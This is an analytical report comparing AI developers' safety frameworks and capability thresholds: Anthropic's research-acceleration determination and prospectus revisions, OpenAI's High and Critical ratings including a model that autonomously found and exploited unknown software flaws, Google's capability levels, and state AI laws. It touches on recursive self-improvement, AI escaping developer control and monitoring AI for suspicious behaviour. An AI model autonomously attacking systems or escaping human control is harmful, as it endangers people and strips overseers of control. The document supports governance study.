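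On November 5, METR released a broader assessment based on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that greater use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration.

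Progress that is "twice as fast as a year earlier" does not settle whether AI has doubled the company's pace. If last year's pace was 1, this year's is 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then the pace without that extra help would have been 1.2, and 2 is only about 1.7 times that. But AI was already helping last year, so the baseline without any AI should be lower. If AI accounted for a fifth of last year's progress, this year's baseline drops to 1.0, and AI has doubled the company's pace. This rough calculation assumes the contributions are additive, but it shows how much the result depends on a baseline that nobody can observe.

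### Met by the company but not by the model

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It revised the passage about this threshold twice in 15 days and released Mythos 5.2 between the two revisions.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
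| October 26 | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
| November 2 | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, had missed an acceleration before, and had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | It doesn't consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
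| November 10 | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" |

The last two statements can both be true, though they look contradictory. In the card, Anthropic assessed whether using Mythos 5.2 within the company doubles the pace of progress. In the amendment, it assessed the company's whole direction, including models it hadn't released, so it could warn about a point the company had not yet reached.

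A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waited for proof would always act late. Anthropic had just admitted to investors that it had noticed one acceleration only in hindsight.

Outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a test score. METR listed forecasts for future models among the things Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the determination depends on those forecasts. The amendment didn't specify which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

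Some people think Mythos 5.2 had already met the threshold. thezvi cites an estimate that progress was 1.88 times as fast as the baseline (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28). The factor was 2 or more in 32 of 100 re-estimates of the trend, so Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had met the threshold. thezvi accuses Anthropic of "grasping at straws" in arguing that the model hadn't.

Whether this argument works depends on who has the burden of proof. A one-in-three chance of being over the threshold would clearly have failed the standard in version 2.0 of the RSP, which put that burden on Anthropic. But if the question is whether the model has probably met the threshold, the same numbers support Anthropic's answer.

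The estimate also doesn't isolate the effect of Mythos 5.2. METR's figure of about 1.9, which might be as high as 3, is for a newer internal model, although thezvi considers the two fairly close in ability. METR had also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. thezvi infers from this that Anthropic may have deliberately weakened the model to stay below a factor of 2. That is possible, but a company could have other reasons to release a model that is worse at AI research, such as not wanting to help its rivals.

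It isn't clear why the determination appeared in the second amendment. Companies often revise a prospectus after the SEC asks questions, but National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* cautions that some changes reflect new developments or management's own choices. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic has a strong reason to disclose a risk there, perhaps earlier than it would in a blog post. Under the cheap-talk model, that legal risk makes the statement more believable than one the company could make without consequences.

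### How outsiders read the determination

The first amendment had already produced alarming headlines. TechCrunch, as listed by Marketplace, ran one saying that Anthropic was "very close" to "self-building AI". That phrase refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Doubling the pace of progress might be a step toward that, but people could still be making all the important decisions.

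Judging by the summary in UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, TechCrunch's article was more careful than its headline and made clear that Anthropic was assessing future models rather than current ones. Anthropic said it didn't currently expect to be able to let Claude safely design its successors without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering changing the RSP to preserve human control.

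After the second amendment, the tech site Gizmodo compared the two texts. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article based on Gizmodo's, correctly explains that Anthropic had reassessed its risks and hadn't shown that AI could improve itself autonomously. But its headline says that Anthropic sounded the alarm about AI that can improve itself. A subheading also says that Anthropic must introduce new safety measures before its shares go on sale, while the text below it says only that the company must consider them.

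The Financial Times covered the determination on November 18, the day before trading began, under the headline "Anthropic's AI advances trigger new safety fears on eve of IPO". According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the story reported that Anthropic had activated part of its RSP. The Techkoll article is in Swedish, was written by AI, and relied on the headline and introduction of the Financial Times story.

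"Activated" had a fairly clear meaning in May 2025, when Anthropic switched on classifiers and new security controls for Opus 4. It is less clear what Anthropic activated in November 2026. The RSP includes plans for this threshold, such as keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems. But Anthropic had already listed these plans among its goals in February and had started some related security projects by April. In the amendment, it wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report further.

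On the same day, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI development, published a statement condemning Anthropic for racing toward recursive self-improvement. Its signatories included the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, and a cofounder of the rival AI company xAI. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable AI while telling potential investors that self-improvement was the company's competitive advantage.

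The original prospectus partly supports this accusation. thezvi reads it as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of Anthropic's business plan. The company also argued in it that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't succeed. Tegmark therefore saw meeting the threshold less as a warning than as evidence that the plan was working. A label can't prevent this disagreement, because people who agree that Anthropic has crossed a line may still disagree about whether it should have been trying to.

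### Whether a number would have been clearer

Under version 2.2 of the RSP, doubling the pace of AI progress would have required at least ASL-4 security. If Anthropic had kept that rule, the news in November might have been "Anthropic activates ASL-4". Anyone who remembered ASL-3 would have understood that the company had moved up a level, even without knowing anything about research automation.

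People noticed the ASL-3 activation faster than the November determination. Anthropic announced the activation, and news outlets covered it the same day. The November determination was one passage in a long legal filing. Zinner looked for a separate announcement two days after the filing and found none in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the Financial Times story appeared eight days after the filing. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 for a major new product. But it had also released one the day before the November filing, and that product's card contained the opposite determination for the model.

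It is less likely that people would have understood ASL-4 better. Anthropic's determination didn't depend on any model it had released, but many would have assumed that Mythos 5.2 was an "ASL-4 model", just as Axios took ASL-3 to be a classification of Opus 4. They also couldn't have told from the number whether the danger came from weapons, cyberattacks or the speed of research. And since Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4 safeguards, even experts couldn't have said exactly what the company had activated.

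Keeping the higher levels might also have delayed the announcement. If declaring that it has reached a threshold commits a company to safeguards it may be unable to build, the company has a reason to keep finding that it hasn't reached it. Anthropic could make its November determination without such a commitment, but this also meant that the determination gave outsiders little idea of what the company would do differently.

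The separate thresholds therefore describe a model better than the old numbers did, though they attract less attention. Anthropic could recover much of what it lost, without bringing back the numbered levels, by keeping a short public table on its policy page. The table would list each threshold, whether the company or a particular model has met it, the date of the decision and what changed as a result. With such a table, readers could have seen the November 10 change in one row instead of having to compare two versions of a prospectus.

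## Whether levels let outsiders compare companies

Anthropic's labels are hard to follow even for people who watch only Anthropic. Many people also want to know whether one company's model is more dangerous, or better guarded, than another's. A bank choosing a supplier might ask this, or a regulator with enough staff to inspect only one company. If the companies' labels are different words for the same things, a short dictionary would be enough to answer the question, and trying to write one is the best way to find out whether the labels match.

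### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, a model can reach High, meaning it would make an existing danger significantly worse, or Critical, meaning it could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI removed its earlier "low" and "medium" levels because they played no practical role in its safety work.

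OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" describe what a model can do. Anthropic's "ASL-3" has described safeguards since October 2024, so it isn't equivalent to High. The closest match for High in biology is CBRN-3, the capability threshold at which Anthropic requires ASL-3 safeguards.

OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, and under the 2025 text it must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

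According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the safeguards for a High model also depend on the kind of danger. A model rated High in biology needs protection against theft and, before release, against misuse. One rated High in cybersecurity probably also needs protection against its own misbehavior if OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. One rated High in self-improvement needs only security. Describing a model as "High" is therefore incomplete without naming the category, such as biology or cybersecurity.

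To decide whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI starts with automated tests that have preset scores. It then applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence, including how good the tests are. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines a CCL as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm if it had no safeguards. There are CCLs for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research.

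Readers who know OpenAI's terms could easily misread Google's. OpenAI uses "Critical" for the higher of its two levels. Google calls all of its thresholds for severe harm "critical capability levels" (CCLs), including one for helping poorly equipped people with CBRN weapons, which is much more like OpenAI's High. The numbers don't distinguish the thresholds either. Every CCL in the current version is a "level 1", even though Google recommends much stronger security for "ML R&D automation level 1", the ability to replace any of its AI research teams, than for "cyber uplift level 1".

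Google also sets an alert threshold for each CCL. A model that reaches the threshold might reach the CCL before the next full assessment, so Google studies how close the model is and makes a response plan. The plan will usually include safeguards, but if the model still seems far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, Google may just move the alert threshold. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. A Google model can therefore reach a named level or threshold without reaching a CCL.

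If a model reaches a CCL for misuse, Google writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it widely. Google bases its security levels on RAND's scale. For CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google adopted only RAND's goals, not its list of concrete measures, and can accept weaker security if that matches what other companies do for similar models. Still, the security levels are the easiest part of Google's vocabulary to compare, because an outside institute wrote the scale.

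In their 2025 frameworks, Meta and Microsoft also used "high" and "critical", but for levels of risk, and Amazon wrote of "critical capability thresholds". xAI reports many of its results as rates. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the model complied with 8% to 10% of the requests in a test of harmful multi-step tasks. That rate measures how the model behaves with its safeguards on, whereas OpenAI's High concerns what a model could do without them.

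### Translating the biology labels of 2025

Between May and August 2025, all three companies announced concerns about a model's knowledge of biological weapons. In May, Anthropic used ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High. Google DeepMind released its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) on August 1. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, Google reported that this model might have reached the alert threshold for "CBRN uplift level 1".

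| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | ASL-3 | High | Alert threshold for CBRN uplift level 1 |
| Who gets the help | People with basic technical training | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | People with few resources |
| What it helps with | Getting and using CBRN weapons | Creating known biological or chemical threats | CBRN attacks |
| Compared with | The online resources of 2023 | The tools of 2021 | A world without generative AI |
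| What the company concluded | It can't rule the ability out | It has no definitive evidence, but will assume the ability as a precaution | The model may have reached a warning point below the CCL |
| What follows | Classifiers and stronger security | Misuse safeguards and High security | A response plan |

Google's baseline and response plan come from its 2026 text, so they may not exactly match the rules it applied to Deep Think. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows that version 2 of the framework was in force in August 2025 and version 3 followed in September.

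Anthropic and OpenAI describe almost the same person, someone with some scientific training but no expertise in weapons. Google instead defines the person by their resources. A trained microbiologist with no money would count for Google but not for the other two. Google's 2026 version also includes people with medium resources, so the group has grown since Deep Think came out.

None of the companies specifies how much help is too much. Anthropic requires the help to be significant and OpenAI requires it to be "meaningful", while Google asks whether it would add to the expected harm "at severe scale". They also measure the help from different starting points. If a novice's chance of making a weapon was 1% with the tools of 2021 and 1.5% with the online resources of 2023, a new model that raises it to 3% has tripled the chance by OpenAI's baseline but only doubled it by Anthropic's. The real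 difference between the baselines is probably smaller, since textbooks didn't change much in two years.

OpenAI also leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, which it says nobody can fully study without classified information. In principle, a model that could help only with radiological weapons would need ASL-3 without being rated High. This made little difference in 2025, because Anthropic's public evidence was also almost all about biology. "CBRN-3" and "High in biology" are roughly equivalent.

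The two companies also had similar evidence. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* acknowledges that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), an OpenAI employee says that releasing the model without strong safeguards would still have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5 three weeks later, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

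However, Anthropic's policy required this caution. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no such rule, so the company chose to be cautious. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, but doesn't promise that it will always do so.

Google's statement was different because it concerned an alert threshold that Google had deliberately set below the CCL. The Decoder made this less clear by writing that Deep Think had "crossed a critical threshold" and explaining only in the next sentence that this meant an early warning. A reader who knew OpenAI's terms might have thought Google's model was the most dangerous of the three.

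These differences in standards of proof can even lead outsiders to rank models in the wrong order. Suppose three companies agree that a model becomes dangerous at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that their tests can be wrong by 10 points either way. The first company's model scores 62, and the company declares the dangerous level because the true score might be 72. The second company goes by its best estimate, so it declares nothing when its model scores 69. The third company's model scores 65, which is above its alert threshold of 60, so it announces an alert but doesn't declare the dangerous level. Anyone who ranked the models by these labels would rank the model that scored 62 as the most dangerous and the one that scored 69 as the least.

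The safeguards are even harder to compare. Anthropic aimed its classifiers at long exchanges rather than single facts. OpenAI told Fortune that ChatGPT agent would refuse prompts that might be meant to help with a bioweapon, and that its systems would flag suspicious requests for experts to review. These descriptions don't make clear which company's safeguards would stop more attackers.

Anthropic at least described its security measures. An outside analyst complained in *ChatGPT Agent* that OpenAI hadn't even said whether it had High security in place, and that the standard was so vague that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". A customer who treats ASL-3 and High as equivalent will therefore be roughly right about what worried the companies, but may be badly wrong about how well they protect their models.

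### Translating "Critical" in 2026

Companies' levels are harder to compare in cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in this area. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), published the same month, reports that the model was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor and had reached the alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level, according to a section quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' documents. Also in February, Anthropic removed the references to cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

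The companies' thresholds measure different things, so these results don't show that OpenAI's model was the most dangerous and Anthropic's the safest. OpenAI defines High by what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. Google's CCL depends on whether the model would add to expected harm on a severe scale. A model that could automate many attacks, each doing little damage, might be High without reaching Google's CCL. Anthropic was silent because its policy had no cyber threshold, and neither did the previous version. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to be catastrophic, though the company gave no explanation.

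OpenAI then used its higher level for the first time. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company announced that it couldn't rule out that an unreleased model called Astra was Critical. Under its framework, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks that use them, or
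- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws published more recently. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it found and exploited unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system that were both well protected.

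The evidence that Astra was dangerous is strong, and far more direct than the evidence about ChatGPT agent. Outsiders still can't check whether Astra meets the definition, which requires "many" systems. OpenAI described one browser and one operating system, and relied on its own judgment of all the evidence.

OpenAI also seems to have used a different standard of proof for Critical than for High. It called ChatGPT agent High because it wasn't sure whether the model had reached that level. When it was similarly unsure about Astra, it tightened security and paused work that didn't meet the new rules, but waited 25 days before calling the model Critical. The delay may not have made anyone less safe, since the precautions came first. But it means that "High" tells outsiders a model may have the ability, while "Critical", at least so far, tells them the company believes it does.

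The consequences of the label weren't settled either. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still rewriting the framework in mid-August 2026, and that new monitoring was adding about 20% to its computing costs. After introducing new safety and security requirements, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on August 28, four days before it declared the model Critical. At the time, only OpenAI could tell whether those requirements met the standard that the 2025 framework called for.

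When OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that this was "the first time any model has posed such a risk". OpenAI had said only that Astra was the first model it had rated Critical. A rival's model could have had the same abilities months earlier without anyone calling it Critical, because the rival doesn't use OpenAI's scale.

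Anthropic's policy has no term comparable to OpenAI's Critical level, but its November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has a similar "Tier 2" for fully autonomous cyberattacks that use newly developed methods. Confusingly, OpenAI also has a Tier 2, in the *Frontier Governance Framework* it wrote to meet legal requirements. OpenAI's Tier 2 uses nearly the same words as its High level, and its Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical. Anthropic's Tier 2 is therefore closer to OpenAI's Tier 3.

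OpenAI's two frameworks set different thresholds for harm. The *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Yet their descriptions of what a model must be able to do are almost the same, so outsiders can't work out the harm from the description, even within a single company.

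### The same test for both companies

Giving models from different companies the same test lets outsiders compare them without translating between the companies' safety levels. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did this with a simulated computer network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

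Someone who had only the labels would probably have ranked the two models in the opposite order and worried more about OpenAI's. OpenAI said in August that it had assessed its earlier models, presumably including GPT-5.5, as High in cybersecurity, while Anthropic's policy gave Mythos Preview no cyber level.

Ten attempts each are too few to be sure that Mythos Preview was better. If the 9 successes had been spread randomly across the 20 attempts, one model would have led by at least three about 37% of the time. But the test does make it hard to believe that Anthropic's model was harmless or belonged in a lower class than GPT-5.5.

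The result was also for a "newer" version of Mythos Preview, so even a product name doesn't always identify what somebody tested. Counting only complete attacks doesn't show how far a model got when it failed. A model that usually stops at step 31 is much more worrying than one that stops at step 5, although both score zero.

Making a shared test longer wouldn't remove all its limits. The test can show that one model does better than another, but somebody still has to decide whether a model that scores 6 out of 10 is dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. A simulated network also can't show what happens when real defenders notice an attack, or whether the finished product's safeguards would have stopped it. Labels are supposed to include a judgment on these matters, so scores can't simply replace them.

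### Comparing the frameworks

Some groups compare the companies' policies instead of their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of 12 companies. All 12 say who is accountable for following the policy and how they will update it. Nine say how often they will run their tests, and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven cover elicitation, which means trying hard enough to bring out a model's full abilities during testing.

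Elicitation matters a lot when comparing labels. A company that doesn't try hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities may honestly report that the model is below a threshold, even though a determined attacker could bring them out. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are among the seven, while xAI isn't. That makes a reassuring result from xAI harder to interpret, though it doesn't prove that xAI tests its models badly, because a company can do more than it writes down.

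A checklist like this is fairly objective, since two people who read the same policy will usually agree on whether it mentions halting development. But it doesn't show how strong the commitment is. METR counts both OpenAI and Google among the eight, though OpenAI's framework requires it to halt in specified circumstances and Google's leaves much more to case-by-case judgment. Such a count also goes out of date. Anthropic is on the list, but in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause.

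The Future of Life Institute publishes an index that rates AI companies on safety. Its *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports whether each of seven companies had run a trial to measure how much its model helps people with a dangerous task. Only Anthropic had, with the planning trial for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had not.

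A yes-or-no indicator of whether a company ran a trial is useful for comparing ASL-3 with High, because it shows that the companies relied on different kinds of evidence. OpenAI did have outside help with ChatGPT agent. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the biosecurity group SecureBio ran its own tests and tried to get around the model's safeguards. But the indicator gives Anthropic a "yes" for running a trial, even though no model could have reached that trial's fivefold threshold. A company that had done excellent laboratory research but run no trial would have got a "no".

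Experts can also judge the quality of a policy directly. A review of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that the new tracked levels and the higher security standard improved the framework. But it calls the governance section thin and objects that Google still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability. Williams and Freund make a similar complaint about Anthropic.

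This kind of review captures more than a checklist does, but it depends more on what the reviewer values. A reviewer who cares most about firm commitments will prefer a company that promises to halt over one that publishes detailed reports and promises less, and a reviewer who cares most about openness may prefer the reverse. Combining these qualities into one score requires deciding how much weight to give each. A high score also doesn't show how dangerous a company's latest model is, since a company with an excellent policy may well have the most dangerous model.

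### Which comparisons hold up

The labels let outsiders check what each company declared and when, even if they don't know how the companies' terms relate. For example, Anthropic used its stronger biology safeguards before OpenAI declared a model High, and OpenAI declared a model Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026.

A missing label is harder to interpret, because the company may have cleared the model, may not have published its results yet, or may not have a label for the danger in question. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety document. A spokesperson said on April 2 that the document was coming, but a week later it still hadn't appeared. OpenAI had published its document for Deep Research weeks late.

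Levels work better for comparing models from the same company. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol at High and Astra at Critical using the same written threshold, and gave both models some of the same tests, so people could reasonably conclude that Astra was more dangerous. These comparisons still require care when the company changes its definitions or its standard of proof between models.

Numbers make comparisons between companies easier, as the thresholds for AI research show. OpenAI can classify a model as Critical if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold, readers could tell that this was well short of OpenAI's fivefold speedup. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI measures the speedup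 from 2024 and Anthropic measures it from an estimate of progress without AI. OpenAI can also classify a model as Critical for being a superhuman research scientist, whatever the pace. Google's threshold is harder to compare, because it requires only that progress has accelerated "substantially".

The companies need good comparisons too, because some of their rules depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another company has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must say so publicly, must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must stay more protective than the other company. Google DeepMind may also consider a rival's weaker safeguards on an equally capable model. Anthropic has promised to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same, as Williams and Freund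 explain.

A company can't answer any of these questions from a rival's label alone. If Anthropic released a model with no cyber level, OpenAI couldn't infer that the model was below High. If Anthropic announced ASL-3, OpenAI would still have to find out how well the safeguards worked. A company that got this wrong might weaken its own protections in response to a danger its rival had already dealt with.

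## Whether laws have adopted the companies' levels

So far, legislators have not required companies to use one set of terms, which would have made the companies easier to compare. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about the most capable AI models, and the European Union has a code of practice for them, but none of these texts mentions ASL-3, High or any other company's level. Legislators instead borrowed the idea behind the levels. A company has to write a safety framework, define its own thresholds and explain which safeguards apply when a model reaches them.

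### What the four texts require

| | Names a company's level? | Company defines its own thresholds? | Penalty for breaking one's own framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Yes, in several tiers if it wants | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (as amended) | No | Yes | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | Yes | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
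| EU code of practice | No | Yes, and it must use tiers | None in the code itself, but the EU can fine companies under the AI Act |

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a framework and comply with it (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so the law allows levels like Anthropic's but doesn't require them. The law uses the word "critical" only in "critical safety incident", a term that covers events such as a theft of model weights that leads to someone's injury and is unrelated to OpenAI's Critical level.

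California did define the harm the thresholds concern. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Information available in similar form without an AI model doesn't count. Every company therefore has to consider the same kind of disaster, but each decides which test result would show that a model could cause one.

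Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois was the third state to use this template and that its law closely follows the definitions and structure of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. The framework must include developers' thresholds and safeguards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Illinois also requires large developers, from January 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with their own frameworks. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. This would partly meet the condition that someone outside the company should check the label. But a finding of full compliance wouldn't show that the company had set its thresholds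 in the right place.

Illinois will also require companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which California and New York don't require, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. People could then collect every company's results automatically, but they would still have to work out what each company's levels mean, because a "Tier 2" cyber result refers to one ability at Anthropic and a different one at OpenAI.

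The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. The code's safety chapter goes further than the American laws by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers, mainly in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. Anthropic made a similar promise to define ASL-4 in advance, but later dropped it. Under the code, OpenAI could need a cybersecurity tier above Critical, since it says Astra has reached that level.

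In Europe, a company that breaks its framework isn't automatically fined, because the code is voluntary. But the breach could be evidence that the company has broken the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum for one violation in California.

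### How a private promise becomes enforceable

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it would have faced no outside penalty for breaking its own policy. California's SB 53 can change that, even though it doesn't mention ASL-3. If a company includes a level in the framework it publishes under the law, it must provide the safeguards it attached to that level. The company chooses the level's name and meaning, but California's attorney general can sue if the company doesn't do what it promised.

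The law also forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, in blog posts and interviews as well as official reports. A company that announces safeguards it doesn't have could therefore be liable for both the announcement and the missing safeguards.

Suppose a developer earned $2 billion last year and trained its new model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its published framework copies version 2.0 of the RSP, in which Anthropic (2024) promised to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that it hadn't. The developer can't rule out that its model would help people build weapons, so it announces that ASL-3 safeguards are in place and releases the model. But on one cloud partner's platform, the classifiers that should block questions about weapons aren't running.

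SB 53 applies in full to this developer, because it used more than 10²⁶ operations and earned more than $500 million. If it had earned only $400 million, it would still have to publish a basic report on the model and avoid misleading people about catastrophic risk. But it wouldn't need a framework, so it would have made no promise that the law could enforce.

The attorney general would next compare the release with the framework. The rules copied from Anthropic require the developer to document how a model will meet the standard, even on a partner's platform. They also let the developer release a dangerous model only after meeting the standard. Releasing the model on a platform without classifiers almost certainly breaks those rules. The state doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt, and the law has no exception for honest mistakes in following a framework.

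The law does make an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the executives' announcement wasn't a violation if they reasonably believed that the classifiers were running everywhere. If an engineer had warned them the day before, that defense would probably fail. The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases the model, including the steps it took to follow its framework. Repeating the false claim in that report might count as a third violation.

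A failure would be much harder to prove if the classifiers were running but missed many dangerous questions. The framework requires evidence that attackers are "highly unlikely" to consistently get dangerous help, and it leaves the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If they reviewed the evidence and approved the release, the developer could argue that it had done what it promised.

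The attorney general might also never find out that classifiers are missing, because the developer doesn't have to report this as a critical safety incident unless it leads to serious harm. If the attorney general does find out, it will probably be from an employee who works on these risks, because SB 53 protects such employees when they report violations.

If a court found three violations and imposed the maximum fine for each, the total would be $3 million, or about 13 hours of this developer's revenue. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation and added the good-faith exception. Under the earlier maximum, the three fines would have totaled $30 million, or about five and a half days of revenue. Even that might be less than the cost of delaying the launch to fix the classifiers. SB 53 provides for fines but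 gives the attorney general no specific power to stop a release.

The developer could also take the easier route of changing its framework before the launch so that the standard no longer covers partner platforms. It would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, which could be after the release. The publication requirement makes quiet changes riskier than they were when Anthropic was revising ASL-3, but a company can still lower its own standard.

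The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to 100 hours of expert red-teaming violates its framework if it stops at 80, while one that commits to "appropriate testing" may have complied after 10. A company's framework also determines whether it can avoid the safeguards by never declaring a level. Under the copied RSP rules, a developer that declares nothing still has to show that its model is below the threshold. But if a framework requires safeguards only once the company decides that a model has reached a level, the company may be able to omit them legally by never making that decision.

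### Anthropic's second framework

In February 2026, Anthropic called the RSP a "voluntary framework" and said it meets the requirements of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code through other public documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI similarly wrote a *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its *Preparedness Framework*.

This separation makes the RSP's terms less enforceable. If ASL-3 appears only in the RSP, Anthropic can say that breaking a promise to provide ASL-3 safeguards when a model needs them isn't a failure to follow the framework it published under SB 53. It still can't legally make a false claim that the safeguards are in place, because the ban on misleading statements covers any claim about how it manages catastrophic risk.

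The separation might not hold up in court. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the RSP well. A prosecutor could argue that the RSP is part of the company's framework whatever the company calls it. Anthropic could reply that the duty covers only the document it published to comply with the law. The second reading seems more natural, but the law's wording doesn't rule out the first.

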